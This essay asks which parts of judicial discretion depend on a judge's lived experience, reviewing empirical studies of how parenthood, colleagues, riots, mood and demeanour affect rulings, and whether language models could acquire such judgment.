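# Judicial discretion: which parts depend on lived experience, and whether language models can learn them

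## What judicial discretion is and what experience could add to it

Judicial discretion is the room the law leaves a judge to choose among several permissible decisions. Judges use it when they set a prison term anywhere between two and ten years, or decide whether a defendant had good cause for missing a hearing. Many lawyers hold that such choices call on lived experience, meaning what a person knows, feels or can do because of what has happened to them, rather than what they have read or heard from others. Paar (2026) argues in *404 Justice Not Found* that discretion draws on a judge's accumulated knowledge and experience, and that AI systems cannot take it over, however much they improve. Courts have started using AI for judicial as well as administrative tasks, according to a review by Daniel Ho of Stanford's RegLab and Helena Lyng-Olsen, reported in The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT*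 (2026).

Paar could be right about some kinds of discretion and wrong about others, because "discretion" covers several different tasks and "experience" covers several different things that a judge might bring to them.

### Where rules run out

*The Concept of Law* (1961), by the philosopher H. L. A. Hart, gives the best-known account of why judges have discretion. Hart imagines a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a motor car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or an electric toy car. There are reasons for and against calling these things vehicles, and no shared convention settles the matter. Hart calls this feature of general words open texture. Further rules about how to interpret the first rule reduce the number of doubtful cases without eliminating them, because they use general words too.

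Hart thinks better drafting would not remove the problem, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so their aims stay partly unformed. Whoever banned vehicles had decided that quiet mattered more than letting cars and buses in, but had never weighed quiet against the pleasure of children in toy cars. When a case about a toy car arises, the judge has to do that weighing, by asking whether the toy car resembles the clear cases closely enough in the respects that matter. The answer may be rational and still be, in Hart's words, "in effect a choice".

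The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin, Hart's most prominent critic, thought people used the word "discretion" confusedly. *The Model of Rules* (Dworkin, 1967) separates two weak senses of the word from a strong one. If a lieutenant orders a sergeant to pick the five most experienced men for a patrol, the sergeant has discretion in a weak sense, because the order sets a standard that nobody can apply mechanically. A baseball umpire has discretion in another weak sense, because nobody will review the call, even though the runner either beat the ball to the base or did not. The sergeant has strong discretion if the order is to pick any five men, because no standard from above then binds the choice, though the sergeant can still choose foolishly.

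Dworkin accepts that judges have discretion in the weak senses but denies that they have it in the strong sense. Besides rules, the law contains principles, such as that people should not profit from their own wrongs, and these still bind the judge when no rule settles the case. A judge in a hard case is therefore like the sergeant who has to pick the most experienced men, since both can choose wrongly.

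It is less clear how far apart the two were. Shiner, another philosopher of law, argues that Hart's own language and metaphors opened the way to Dworkin's attack. Hart does write that we settle the unforeseen case by choosing between the competing interests "in the way which best satisfies us", which sounds a lot like the sergeant with a free hand. But five years before the book, Hart wrote an essay on discretion for a Harvard faculty seminar. Shaw (2013), in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, recovered the text from the law school's archives. In the essay, Hart places discretion between personal whim and the application of a clear rule, and whoever exercises it has to reason from principles, which is much closer to Dworkin's first sergeant.

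If Dworkin is right, a hard case has a right answer, and experience helps to the extent that it brings the judge closer to it. If Hart is right, two experienced judges can reason well and reach opposite, equally lawful results, and their experience may explain their choices without making either one better.

### One defendant, four kinds of choice

In *The art of judging in the era of AI*, Schwartz (2026), a sitting California judge, describes where discretion arises in a trial judge's ordinary work: statutes that explicitly grant it, tests that tell the court to balance several factors, standards such as reasonableness or the interests of justice, and the shaping of the final order.

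Carol Dunn, an invented defendant, is thirty-four, has one old conviction for theft and is charged with robbing a pharmacy. The cashier testifies that she shouldered past him and emptied the till. The court releases her before trial, and she misses a hearing. She says that her six-year-old son had an asthma attack that morning, that she sat with him in an emergency room for hours and that her phone was dead. The court later convicts her. In her jurisdiction the minimum sentence for robbery is two years in prison, the statute does not mention children, and her son has nobody else to look after him.

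The judge has to decide whether to believe the story about the hospital. Whether the story is true is a matter of fact, like whether the runner reached the base in time, and the judge has the same kind of discretion as the umpire. Appeal courts rarely disturb a trial judge's view of a witness, so the finding usually stands even if it is wrong.

Another question is whether Carol will come to court next time if the judge releases her again. This too has a true answer, but nobody can know it yet, and nobody will ever learn it if the judge keeps her in jail.

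Setting the penalty is different. The judge may weigh the cashier's fright, the old conviction, the need to deter other people and the effect on the boy. Schwartz points out that when the law lists factors without saying how much each should count, no calculation yields the correct weights. She writes that "the weighing was the judging." No later event will show whether three years or four was the right sentence.

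Finally, the judge may think that two years is too much for this woman and this child and look for a lawful way to sentence below the minimum, which is a choice about whether the rule should apply in this case.

Hart's essay sorts discretion in law into three kinds, and Carol's case has examples of each. Legislators sometimes grant discretion expressly, as with the sentencing range above the minimum. Sometimes it is tacit, because the drafters meant the rule to settle every case and it doesn't. Robbery typically requires force, for example, and deciding whether shouldering past a cashier counts as force is like deciding what counts as a vehicle under a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Officials also sometimes have the power to set aside a rule that everyone accepts as valid. Hart's example is the pardon. Deciding whether to believe a witness doesn't obviously fit any of these kinds, since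 the rule may be clear and only the facts in doubt. But it is a large part of what trial judges do, and perhaps the part for which people most often credit experience.

### What "experience" can mean

Lawyers writing on this subject quote a sentence by Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court: "The life of the law has not been logic: it has been experience." The sentence comes near the opening of *The Common Law* (1881), where Holmes was explaining how legal rules came to be what they are, though on its own it can sound like an argument for seasoned judges. He goes on to name the needs that people felt at the time, their moral and political theories, their hunches about public policy and even the prejudices that judges share with everyone else.

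One of the book's examples shows how long a span of history Holmes had in mind. In early Greek and Roman law, the owner of an ox or a slave that had done harm handed the offender over to the victim for vengeance. Payment began as a way to buy off that vengeance. Roman law later made ship-owners and innkeepers liable for the wrongs of their staff, and Holmes traces a line from there to the modern rule that a baker pays when the delivery man runs somebody over with the cart. Nobody alive went through that history. Holmes learned it from books, and a language model (an AI system that developers train on very large amounts of text) can learn it from the same books. Holmes's sentence therefore isn't evidence that lived experience gives a judge something books can't.

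When people say that a judge needs experience, they could mean at least four things.

Experience could give a judge information about how people live. Carol's story sounds different to someone who knows how long a child with asthma may wait in an emergency room, or how often people on low incomes go without a working phone. A judge who has brought up a child alone may know this without asking. Hart relies on this sort of knowledge to explain why the law can use a standard as loose as reasonable care. He says the situations vary enormously but are made up of "familiar features of common experience". It seems that someone who lacks this familiarity could get it by reading.

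Experience could give judges a perceptual skill. After hearing thousands of witnesses, a judge may notice a hesitation that a newcomer would miss, as a mechanic hears a fault in an engine. People with skills like this often can't say what they are responding to. Paar relies on this point, which philosophers discuss as tacit knowledge. One difficulty is that judges seldom learn afterwards which witnesses lied, whereas a mechanic can open the engine and find out.

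Lived experience could teach a judge what something feels like, such as the fear of a parent whose child can't breathe, or a first night in a cell. The legal debate about empathy is about whether a judge needs the feeling itself or only an accurate idea of it.

Experience might also add something other than knowledge. A judge could stand trial, lose a child to foster care or go to prison, and some lawyers think Carol is entitled to a decision by someone who could face these things. On their view, a machine that made exactly the same decisions as a good judge would still not give her that.

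### What the judge has and the file lacks

Arthur Dyevre and Ahmad Shahvaroughi, who study courts empirically at Leuven, have a compact way of writing down the difference between a judge and a machine. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, devised it for the prediction of crime and missed court dates. Call the outcome Y, so that for Carol Y is whether she appears at the next hearing. A predictive tool works from recorded information, X: her age, the charge, the old conviction, the earlier missed date. The Public Safety Assessment, a scoring tool for decisions before trial in American courts, uses nine factors. The tool's prediction is some function of X and nothing else:

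Ŷ(machine) = f(X)

The judge has X too, and also meets things in the courtroom that the file does not contain. Some of them are real evidence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these U, and their examples are an expression of remorse and a gang tattoo. Others are noise, ε: cues that stand out but carry little or no information, among which they count demeanour (how a person looks and sounds, as distinct from what they say) and the judge's own fatigue. So

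Ŷ(judge) = g(X, U, ε)

where g is the judge's way of turning all this into a prediction. The case for using machines is that f(X) may land closer to Y than the judge does, in spite of having less to go on, because a formula treats the same inputs the same way every time. The case for judges is that U may be worth more than the noise that comes in with it.

Experience could affect U, g or ε, and each effect would feel like insight to the judge. A judge who has nursed an asthmatic child may notice a detail in Carol's account that a colleague misses, which enlarges U. The same judge may weigh the detail more accurately, which improves g. Or the judge may feel sympathy that has no bearing on whether Carol will come back, and that sympathy belongs to ε.

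The line between U and ε is also less firm than it looks. Remorse counts as evidence and demeanour as noise, yet a judge sees remorse mostly through demeanour, such as a lowered voice or tears. Whether Carol's tears are evidence or noise is an empirical question. Researchers on bail have tried to answer questions like this by working back from outcomes.

Y and Ŷ concern only prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use a separate symbol, D, for the decision, because a judge who correctly predicts that Carol will not reoffend may still send her to prison as retribution or to deter others. A judge's life experience can also affect how they weigh these aims, and a forecast would not capture that influence.

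### How a language model comes to give an answer

The risk tools just described are mostly simple statistics. Researchers choose the form of f in advance, from theory or earlier studies, and the weights on the nine factors of the Public Safety Assessment appear to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method, with rounding to make scoring easy. In machine learning, a program instead fits many versions of f to past records and keeps the one that predicts Y most accurately. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one advanced system of this sort in real use for predicting crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Language models are also a product of machine learning, but they first learn to predict text. Developers start with a program that contains billions of adjustable numbers and have it predict the next word, or strictly the next fragment of a word, in passages from an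 enormous body of text. After each attempt, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. After enough repetitions, the system can continue almost any text, including a sentencing judgment. The developers then tune it with example answers, ratings of which of two replies is better, and tasks whose results a computer can check. To use the finished system, someone writes a prompt containing instructions and material such as a case file. The model produces its reply piece by piece, usually with an element of chance, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Ho, speaking to The Verge, objected to the idea that ChatGPT or Claude works as a "lookup engine for American English" because it leaves out all this training and tuning.

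Unless someone has trained the model further on court records, nobody has fitted it to data on who came back and who didn't, so its forecast for Carol is based on what people have written about defendants. Its judgment of a proper sentence comes partly from legal texts and partly from the preferences of the people who rated its replies. But its X can include far more than nine factors. It can take in the transcript of her explanation, a letter from the hospital and the probation officer's report, and many current models also accept sound and images. Much of what counts as U for a scoring tool is therefore input for a language model, though the model still has no access to what nobody wrote down or recorded.

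Schwartz worries that the form of a model's output can hide other lawful options from the judge, even when the model makes no mistake. A model asked about Carol's sentence may set out the factors, weigh them and recommend a lawful three years in smooth prose, and the judge may overlook that two and a half or four years would have been just as lawful. Schwartz calls this discretion flattening. She concedes that a skilful advocate's brief can do the same, but replies that people tend to grant machines an authority they would not grant the advocate.

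### Three questions to put to each kind of discretion

*Do people with the experience decide differently?* Answering this requires comparing decisions in similar cases. Some courts assign cases at random, so researchers can compare what different judges do with similar caseloads. Other researchers run vignette experiments, in which they ask people or models to decide an invented case and vary its details. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum and immigration courts that found extreme variation among judges despite random assignment. That alone doesn't show that the judges' lives cause the variation. And if judges who have been single parents treat Carol the same way their colleagues do, that experience makes no difference to this decision, even if they understand her better.

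Whether the difference is an improvement is easiest to measure for predictions, which is why Dyevre and Shahvaroughi concentrate on them. Carol either appears in court or she doesn't, whereas the legal correctness of an opinion or the right size of a damages award is hard to measure. But researchers usually measure reoffending by new arrests or convictions, which depend partly on how many police are around, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in missed court dates. An accurate forecast also doesn't settle what to do with it. If Carol has a 20 per cent chance of missing her next hearing, somebody still has to decide whether that is enough to jail her, which is a value judgment.

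A story like the one about the hospital is either true or false, but researchers know which only in staged experiments or when decisive evidence surfaces later. The sentence has no correct length, or at least none that anyone can observe. Researchers instead check whether similar cases get similar sentences, whether other judges agree, whether the sentence survives an appeal, and whether the people affected accept it. These measures can favour different deciders. A machine that involves no randomness gives every defendant with Carol's file the same sentence, so it scores perfectly on consistency even if the sentence is bad.

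*Can it be conveyed in text or data?* Paar says no, for two distinct reasons. One concerns what the data contain. Each opening for discretion arises from the particular circumstances of a case, so past decisions almost never contain the same one. A system trained on past decisions also treats the differences between judges as noise. If one judge went below the minimum for a mother like Carol and another refused, the system will tend towards the most common result and learn nothing about how either judge chose.

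This is a fair description of a system that learns from pairs of facts and outcomes. It fits language models less well, because their training text also includes judges' written reasons, dissents, memoirs and counsel's arguments, where people explain at length how they weighed one thing against another. Judges don't meet the identical case twice either, so they generalise from somewhat similar ones, as anyone defending the machine would say it does. Still, written reasons are an incomplete record of how somebody decided, and if what matters is a skill that judges can't describe, the text may leave it out. Paar argues from the nature of the task and reports no experiments with current models on discretionary cases, so this part of the argument could still be tested.

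Paar's other reason is that the law entrusts the choice to the particular judge, who must make it "from within" according to an innate sense of justice and may not simply adopt what other judges did. This requirement is about who decides, so no amount of data would let a model meet it, even if the model copied a wise judge's choices perfectly.

The data question can be tested fairly directly by writing down what the experienced judge is supposed to know and giving it to a judge without that experience, or to a language model. Suppose a page on how emergency rooms deal with asthmatic children is enough to bring a childless judge or a language model to the same view of Carol's excuse as a judge who is a single parent. Then the parent's advantage was information. If a gap remains and the parent's view proves more accurate, the experience included something that the page left out.

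## How judges' lives and careers change their decisions

It is hard to tell whether experience changes judges, because people choose most of their experiences. If former public defenders turn out to be lenient judges, the work may have made them lenient, or they may have chosen it because they already were. The most informative studies therefore use experiences that happen more or less by chance, such as the sex of a child, a riot in the district or the colleagues a court assigns to the same case.

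### Daughters

Couples who decide to have a child can't choose whether it is a girl. Glynn and Sen (2015), in *Identifying Judicial Empathy*, used this fact to study judges on the US Courts of Appeals, the federal courts just below the Supreme Court, where panels of three decide by majority. They traced the families of 224 judges through obituaries, alumni newsletters and directories, and gathered 990 cases from 1996 to 2002 about women's rights or discrimination against women, most of them employment suits. They counted a vote as feminist if it at least partly favored the woman.

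Among judges with the same number of children, those with at least one daughter cast feminist votes about seven percentage points more often than those without. Having more than one daughter did not widen the gap. Among judges with only one child, the gap was sixteen points, but that group had just 21 judges. Across roughly 3,000 published cases on every kind of legal question, having a daughter made no detectable difference.

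Glynn and Sen consider several reasons why having a daughter might change a judge's decisions. Fathers may want to protect their daughters, but then they should also be harder on criminal defendants, especially in sexual assault cases, and they weren't. Daughters may lobby their fathers, as Justice Harry Blackmun's three apparently did, but then one would expect judges with more daughters to face more pressure, and on more subjects than sex discrimination. The remaining explanations are that a judge may have learned from a daughter what it is like to be a young woman at work, or may have gained a stake in her career and so in laws that protect it.

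Learning and self-interest predict different results for mothers. A female judge has little to learn from her daughter about being a woman at work, but she has the same stake in her daughter's career as a father does. Glynn and Sen found a clear effect among men but not among women, and so lean towards learning. Their estimates are eight points for men and five for women, but the comparison included only 26 women, so the margin of error on the women's estimate includes both zero and eight. Glynn and Sen acknowledge that they can't settle the matter, and that the lobbying theory makes the same predictions as learning if daughters lobby only about women's issues.

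The results show that something the judges didn't choose in their home lives changed how they voted on a related subject. The effect is about half the size of the gap between judges appointed by Republican and Democratic presidents in the same data.

### When a colleague has had the experience

Researchers can't randomly assign a judge's sex, so in *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging*, Boyd, Epstein and Martin (2010) paired each vote by a woman on the Courts of Appeals with the most similar vote by a man, based on factors such as the judge's ideology, the year and the lower court's decision. They did this in thirteen areas of law, including disability, abortion, the death penalty and the environment. Men and women differed only in cases about sex discrimination at work, where women were about ten percentage points more likely to vote for the person alleging discrimination. Without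 matching, using only the usual statistical controls, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

A second comparison is more reliable because courts assign judges to panels almost at random. When a woman sat on the panel, the men beside her were 12 to 14 percentage points more likely to vote for the plaintiff in a sex discrimination case, with or without matching. In the statistical model, even the most conservative man on a mixed panel had more than a 20 per cent chance of siding with the plaintiff, while the most liberal man on an all-male panel had less.

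Boyd and her co-authors use this to choose between theories. If women reasoned in a different moral voice, as the psychologist Carol Gilligan's work suggests, they should differ from men across most of the law. If they saw themselves as representing women, they should also differ on abortion and sexual harassment, and their male colleagues would have no reason to follow them. The only theory that predicts both the narrow range of the differences and the effect on men is that women bring information, which men find credible because women have faced discrimination in their own working lives.

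The argument has two weaknesses. First, if women have special information about any subject, it should be sexual harassment, but the matched data showed no difference in those cases. Other researchers did find a difference in a larger set of harassment cases. Second, a man may vote with a female colleague without having learned anything from her, because dissenting takes effort and sours relations. Boyd and her co-authors had too few panels with two women and one man to test this properly.

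The same pattern is starker for race. *Racial Diversity and Judicial Influence on Appellate Courts* (Kastellec 2013) examines 182 constitutional challenges to affirmative action programmes from 1971 to 2008. Black judges voted to uphold the programme 94 per cent of the time, and other judges about half the time. When a Black judge sat on the panel, the other members' support rose from 53 to 81 per cent, though statistical matching reduced that gap to about 20 points. Panels with a Black member upheld nine programmes in ten. But the dataset includes only 32 votes by Black judges, from 18 judges in all. Hispanic judges did not vote differently from white judges or influence their colleagues' votes.

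Kastellec sets out three ways this might happen. The Black judge may offer arguments and facts that the others lacked. The others may go along with the judge's vote to avoid a split. Or the judge's mere presence may change how they approach the case. To show that presence can matter on its own, Kastellec cites a mock-jury experiment by Samuel Sommers. Non-Black jurors who knew they would sit with Black jurors were less likely to think a Black defendant guilty even before discussion began, and they got more facts right once it did. Justice Antonin Scalia described something similar on the Supreme Court, where Thurgood Marshall "could be a persuasive force just by sitting there." Because each judge brings both a vote and personal characteristics to the panel, and outsiders can't hear the deliberation, Kastellec accepts that court records can't cleanly separate the three.

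If colleagues respond to the information a judge shares, then judges who never faced discrimination can gain some of the knowledge that comes from it by listening, and in principle by reading. If they respond to the judge's presence, a memo with the same content would affect them much less.

In *Politics, Identity, and Class Certification on the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, Burbank and Farhang found that panels with one African American judge, or with two women, were more likely to let plaintiffs sue together as a class, though one woman made no difference. This is hard to explain by information judges gain from experience, because class certification is a procedural question that comes up in many kinds of lawsuit, and it is hard to name a life experience that would inform a view on it. General sympathy with people who sue large organisations, or a difference in outlook that the researchers'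 measures of ideology miss, seems at least as likely an explanation.

### Riots

Indian states move judges between courts every two or three years and keep them away from their home districts, so judges with very different childhoods end up hearing similar cases in the same place. In *The Early Origins of Judicial Stringency in Bail Decisions*, Bharti and Roy (2021) matched the biographies of 668 judges in Uttar Pradesh to the dates and places of Hindu–Muslim riots. About 210 of the judges had been under the age of six or so when a riot broke out in their home district. Bharti and Roy compared judges from the same district who were born in different years, using 323,380 bail applications decided between 2014 and 2018. Judges exposed to a riot in early childhood refused bail about six percentage points more often, a difference equal to 16 per cent of the average rate.

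Hindu judges who had been exposed to riots as children were stricter towards both Hindu and Muslim defendants, by about five and seven points respectively, so hatred of the other community does not explain the effect well. Fear does not fit well either, because one would expect the bloodiest riots to have the largest effect. The effect came mainly from riots in which few people were killed or injured but the authorities imposed long lockdowns or made many arrests. It was also concentrated among judges who had been between three and six at the time. Bharti and Roy suggest that these children, perhaps by watching their parents, came to trust the state to keep order, and that as judges they still side with it against the individual.

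The inference is clever, but it takes many steps. Nobody asked the judges what they thought of the state. The software that inferred defendants' religion from their names was wrong about a fifth of the time, which would make a real difference in how judges treated Hindus and Muslims harder to detect. A judge who was four during the lockdown may not know that it has any bearing on a bail hearing, so the experience shapes decisions without the judge being able to give it as a reason.

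Riots later in life do produce group loyalty. In *The Lifecycle of Judicial Bias*, Yoresh and Zou (2026) used the same rotation system and more than four million criminal cases from across India to first measure how much more often each judge acquitted defendants of the judge's own religion than others. An earlier study of Indian courts had found no religious bias on average. Yoresh and Zou explain that defendants can still face very unequal treatment because judges are spread evenly on both sides of zero, with some favouring their own group and others favouring the other one. For a defendant who shares the judge's religion, moving from a judge a quarter of the way up this range to one three quarters of the way up increases the acquittal advantage by 7.5 points.

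They then studied Uttar Pradesh, where they had the judges' biographies. A communal riot near a judge's court during the judge's first five years of service raised acquittals of defendants of their own religion by 17.5 per cent. Later riots had no significant effect. Early riots also had no significant effect on judges who were working at the time alongside colleagues of the other religion, particularly colleagues of the same sex or a similar age. Conflict in childhood had no effect on this favouritism by itself, which agrees with Bharti and Roy, but judges who had lived through it reacted far more strongly to a riot early in their careers.

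Biased colleagues can also influence a judge's decisions. When a judge who strongly favoured their own religion joined a court, the judges already there became 3.2 percentage points less likely to acquit defendants of a different religion from their own, and the effect lasted for more than a year. It appeared only between judges of the same sex. Indian trial judges decide cases alone, so this influence occurred outside the courtroom. The judges who changed had previously been more lenient to defendants of the other religion, so by this measure they moved towards treating both groups alike.

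Influence between judges is weak evidence that they have learned anything worth knowing from each other. Boyd and her co-authors found that judges changed after sitting with someone whose life had been different from theirs, as did Kastellec, but here the same sort of change came from sitting with a prejudiced colleague.

### Careers and legal training

Work experience is harder to study than parenthood because judges choose their earlier jobs. Allison Harris and Maya Sen have found that federal judges who used to be public defenders are less likely than their colleagues to send defendants to prison. Random assignment of cases makes the defendants comparable, but the judges may have differed before they chose their jobs. The difference in sentencing could come from years of visiting clients in jail, from loyalty to the defence side, or from the beliefs that led these judges to defend poor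 clients. *Broadening Diversity on the Bench* (2018), a law-review note on the Courts of Appeals, found that past work as a prosecutor had no significant effect on how a judge voted, but that having a former prosecutor on the panel could influence the other two judges.

Yoresh and Zou cite a study of American bail hearings by David Arnold and colleagues, which found more bias against Black defendants among inexperienced and part-time judges. Judges may become less biased with experience, or the more biased ones may leave sooner.

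The best evidence that a legal career changes how people reason is an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues (2016). *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* reports how 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public answered problems of statutory interpretation. In one problem, people had left reusable water containers in a desert, and participants had to decide whether this broke a law against littering. Some read that the containers belonged to a group helping migrants, and others that they belonged to workers building a border fence. The public's reading of the statute followed their cultural values, and the law students' did so only a little less, but the judges' and lawyers' did not. The judges' cultural values did still divide them over climate change and legalising marijuana, as the public's did.

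Law students have read many of the same statutes and cases as lawyers, so reading law doesn't seem to be enough to produce this resistance. Lawyers may develop the rest in practice, by seeing over many years which arguments win and lose in front of other lawyers. But Kahan and his colleagues compared different people at one moment rather than following the same people through a career, so some of the gap may come from who stays in the profession. The resistance was also limited to legal reasoning, and the problems were short and tidy, with no frightened migrant in front of the person deciding. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite experiments and court records in which ideology did distort how people weighed evidence and read precedents.

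Professional experience seems to have the opposite effect from daughters and riots, making judges with different lives more alike on one kind of question. That would also explain why Boyd and her co-authors found that men and women voted alike in twelve of thirteen areas of law, since they all had the same training and much the same career.

### Hunger, sleep and football

A judge's physical state may also affect decisions. The best-known study of this, *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), examined 1,112 rulings by eight experienced Israeli judges on parole boards, mostly on requests for release. Two food breaks divided the day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of each session and almost none by the end. Danziger and his colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tire judges,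 who then fall back on the easier choice of leaving the prisoner's situation unchanged.

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of cases was not random. Boards tried to finish the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who succeeded about 15 per cent of the time compared with 35 per cent for those with one, usually came last. Danziger and his colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they controlled for legal representation. Andreas Glöckner then showed by simulation that a judge who never gets tired could produce much of the same decline. Because favourable rulings took longer to deliver, a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will leave mostly quick refusals for the end of the session. Part of the effect may still be real, but the fall from 65 per cent to zero is not a reliable measure of how hunger affects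 judges.

The evidence that sleep affects sentencing is weaker. Kyoungmin Cho, Christopher Barnes and Cristiano Guanara reported in 2017 that American federal judges gave sentences about 5 per cent longer on the Monday after the clocks go forward and people lose some sleep. Holger Spamann reanalysed the sentencing data and found that the result did not hold up.

The evidence on mood is better, because football results have nothing to do with the order of cases. In *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan (2018) studied juvenile court decisions in Louisiana from 1996 to 2012. Judges imposed longer terms on young offenders in the week after the state university's team lost a game it was expected to win, but unexpected wins had no effect. The effect came mainly from judges with degrees from that university, and Black defendants received most of the extra time. Bias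 can also arise without an outside event. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report evidence that judges sometimes commit the gambler's fallacy, so that after a run of decisions one way, they are more likely to decide the next case the other way, whatever its merits.

### Insight or bias

No theory of law makes a football result relevant to a teenager's sentence, so when judges' sentences change with the result, researchers can call that bias without knowing what the right sentence was. The same is true when judges favour defendants of their own religion after a riot. Evidence that judges respond to a factor the law declares irrelevant is enough to show bias.

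Having a daughter is different, because the experience bears on the subject of the case. If two judges differ only in that one has a daughter and the other a son, and a plaintiff wins before one but would have lost before the other, then one of the judges has presumably made a mistake, at least if Dworkin is right that hard cases have right answers. Glynn and Sen's data can't show which one, because there is no independent record of which employers discriminated. The finding could equally be called a "sons effect", in which judges who have raised only boys side with women seven points less often than they should. A critic at the legal news site Above the Law observed that people tend to speak of empathy when they like the results and of bias when they don't.

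Yoresh and Zou treat equal acquittal rates for the two religions as the mark of an unbiased judge, which is reasonable if the cases are equally strong. But if police in some district charge Muslims on weaker evidence, an accurate judge there would acquit Muslims more often and appear biased in their favour. Randomly assigning cases to judges doesn't remove this problem, since every judge would still receive weaker cases against Muslims.

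In bail cases, researchers can check judges' forecasts against outcomes, and they have identified some judges who do better than an algorithm. Bharti and Roy, however, had no data on what released defendants did. Even with such data, they might have found that the strict judges were as accurate as the others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue that much disagreement over leniency is about which error is worse, jailing someone harmless or releasing someone who offends. Living through a riot as a child could change a judge's view of which error is worse without changing the judge's forecasts. That would be a difference in values, of the kind Hart thought the law leaves to the judge, and it would be wrong to call it insight or bias.

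Better data on discrimination cases could help show whether experience gives judges information or affects them through sympathy or self-interest. Information should help judges tell strong claims from weak ones, so judges with daughters should side with women more often when the evidence is good and no more often when it is poor. Sympathy or self-interest would make them side with women more often in both kinds of case. Testing this would require someone to grade the evidence in each case without knowing how the judges had voted. The studies of daughters, sex and race on the Courts of Appeals mostly counted which side won.

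## Reading honesty and remorse from a person's manner

When Carol Dunn explains why she missed her hearing, the judge can notice whether she hesitates, looks at the floor or talks too fast. A transcript records only her words. If experience teaches judges to read these signs, the judge in the room knows something that nobody can learn from the file. Courts have long assumed that experience does teach this, and part of their appeal procedure depends on that assumption.

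### Why appeal courts defer to the judge who was there

The best-known American statement of the rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, North Carolina* (1985). In 1975 a committee of four men and one woman chose Donald Kincaid, aged 24, over Phyllis Anderson, a 39-year-old schoolteacher, to direct the city's recreation programmes. Anderson sued for sex discrimination. The trial judge found that the committee had seriously asked only Anderson how her spouse felt about the job. But Auddie Boone, the woman on the committee, testified that she had said to Kincaid, "and your new bride won't mind." The trial judge took this as a sarcastic aside by someone annoyed at the questions Anderson had faced. The Court of Appeals read the same words in the transcript, took them as a real question and reversed the decision.

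The Supreme Court sided with the trial judge. Appeal judges may reject a finding of fact only if it is "clearly erroneous", which means they must be firmly convinced that the trial judge made a mistake, not just think that they would have decided differently. Justice Byron White, writing for the Court, gave findings about credibility even more protection, because only the trial judge can notice "the variations in demeanor and tone of voice" that affect what a listener understands and believes. If two witnesses each tell a coherent story and no outside evidence contradicts either, an appeal court should almost never overturn the trial judge's choice between them.

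White also wrote that a judge can't shield a finding from review by calling it a credibility finding, since a document may contradict the witness or the story may make no sense. Several of his reasons for deference don't depend on seeing or hearing the witness. Trial judges get better at finding facts with practice, reviewing the facts again takes a great deal of work and adds little accuracy, and the parties shouldn't have to persuade three more judges. He applied the rule even to findings that rest wholly on documents, which appeal judges can read as well as trial judges can, though Justice Harry Blackmun declined to join that part.

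Boone's remark is a good example of what a transcript loses, but the dispute was over what she had meant, and nobody suspected her of lying about it. People often use tone of voice to signal that they are joking. Detecting lies from a person's manner is a different skill, and a court that rightly trusts judges to recognize a joke could still be wrong to trust them to recognize a lie.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *2023 Year-End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2023), Chief Justice John Roberts considered whether AI would make judges obsolete. He accepted the use of cameras instead of line judges at many tennis tournaments, because the ball either hit the line or did not. But judges, he wrote, have to measure the sincerity of a defendant's allocution, the statement a defendant may make before sentencing. A shaking hand, a quivering voice, a bead of sweat or "a fleeting break in eye contact"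 can matter a great deal. He added that most people trust humans more than machines to draw the right inferences from such clues, but he offered no evidence that the human inferences are right. Sincerity also resembles the line call more than he allowed, because the defendant either means the apology or doesn't, although no camera can show which.

### Judges who distrust what they see

British judges used to hold much the same view. Lord Shaw wrote in 1919 that a witness's hesitation, or even "the turns of the eyelid", could leave an impression that no printed page would reproduce. The English Court of Appeal rejected this view in *SS (Sri Lanka) v The Secretary of State for The Home Department* (2018). An asylum seeker had complained that the tribunal judge took more than three months after the hearing to issue a decision, and argued that the judge should have given weight to his manner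 when answering questions. *Miss Demeanour and her concertina*, a legal blog post by suesspiciousminds, quotes a long passage from Lord Justice Leggatt's judgment.

Leggatt thought that inferring honesty from demeanour was "usually unreliable and often dangerous". He quoted an earlier judge, MacKenna, who doubted his own ability to do it. A hesitant witness may be careful or making things up, an emphatic one may be acting, and one who looks at the ground may just be shy. Lord Bingham, later the senior judge in the country, had added that foreign witnesses make the problem worse. If a man gets angry when counsel accuses him of lying, he could be blustering, or he could be honest and insulted. Relying on demeanour, Bingham wrote, usually means giving importance to "deviations from a norm when there is in truth no norm".

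The asylum seeker's barrister then argued that immigration judges become expert at reading witnesses because they watch a great many people of different nationalities give evidence. Leggatt agreed that these judges learn a lot about customs and attitudes, and that this helps them. But he called it hubristic to think that seeing many Tamil witnesses gives a judge "privileged insight" into whether the next one is honest. It could do so only if liars from one ethnic group, or liars in general, shared some outward sign, and he knew of no evidence that they do. He told judges to test what a witness says against the other evidence, the witness's earlier statements and the known facts.

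The Court also held that a long delay is not enough by itself to overturn a decision. An appeal tribunal should examine a late decision with particular care and ask whether the delay made it unsafe. This approach would be hard to justify if a judge's impression of the witness were the best evidence in the case, because that impression fades over months of delay.

Other judges have acted on Leggatt's view. The Upper Tribunal (2019), which hears immigration appeals, set aside a decision against a Pakistani man who feared an honour killing. The first judge had found the man, who was speaking through an interpreter, evasive when he tried to explain why he gave his brother's telephone number to a woman his family would not accept, and noted that he "looked particularly awkward". The judge had made other mistakes, including overlooking possible cultural reasons for what the man did. In a family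 case in Liverpool, a judge let a woman give evidence by video link about abuse she said she had suffered from her brother, although her brother objected that he and the court needed to assess her demeanour. The judge remarked that the body that trains judges in England and Wales now teaches them to be very cautious about demeanour.

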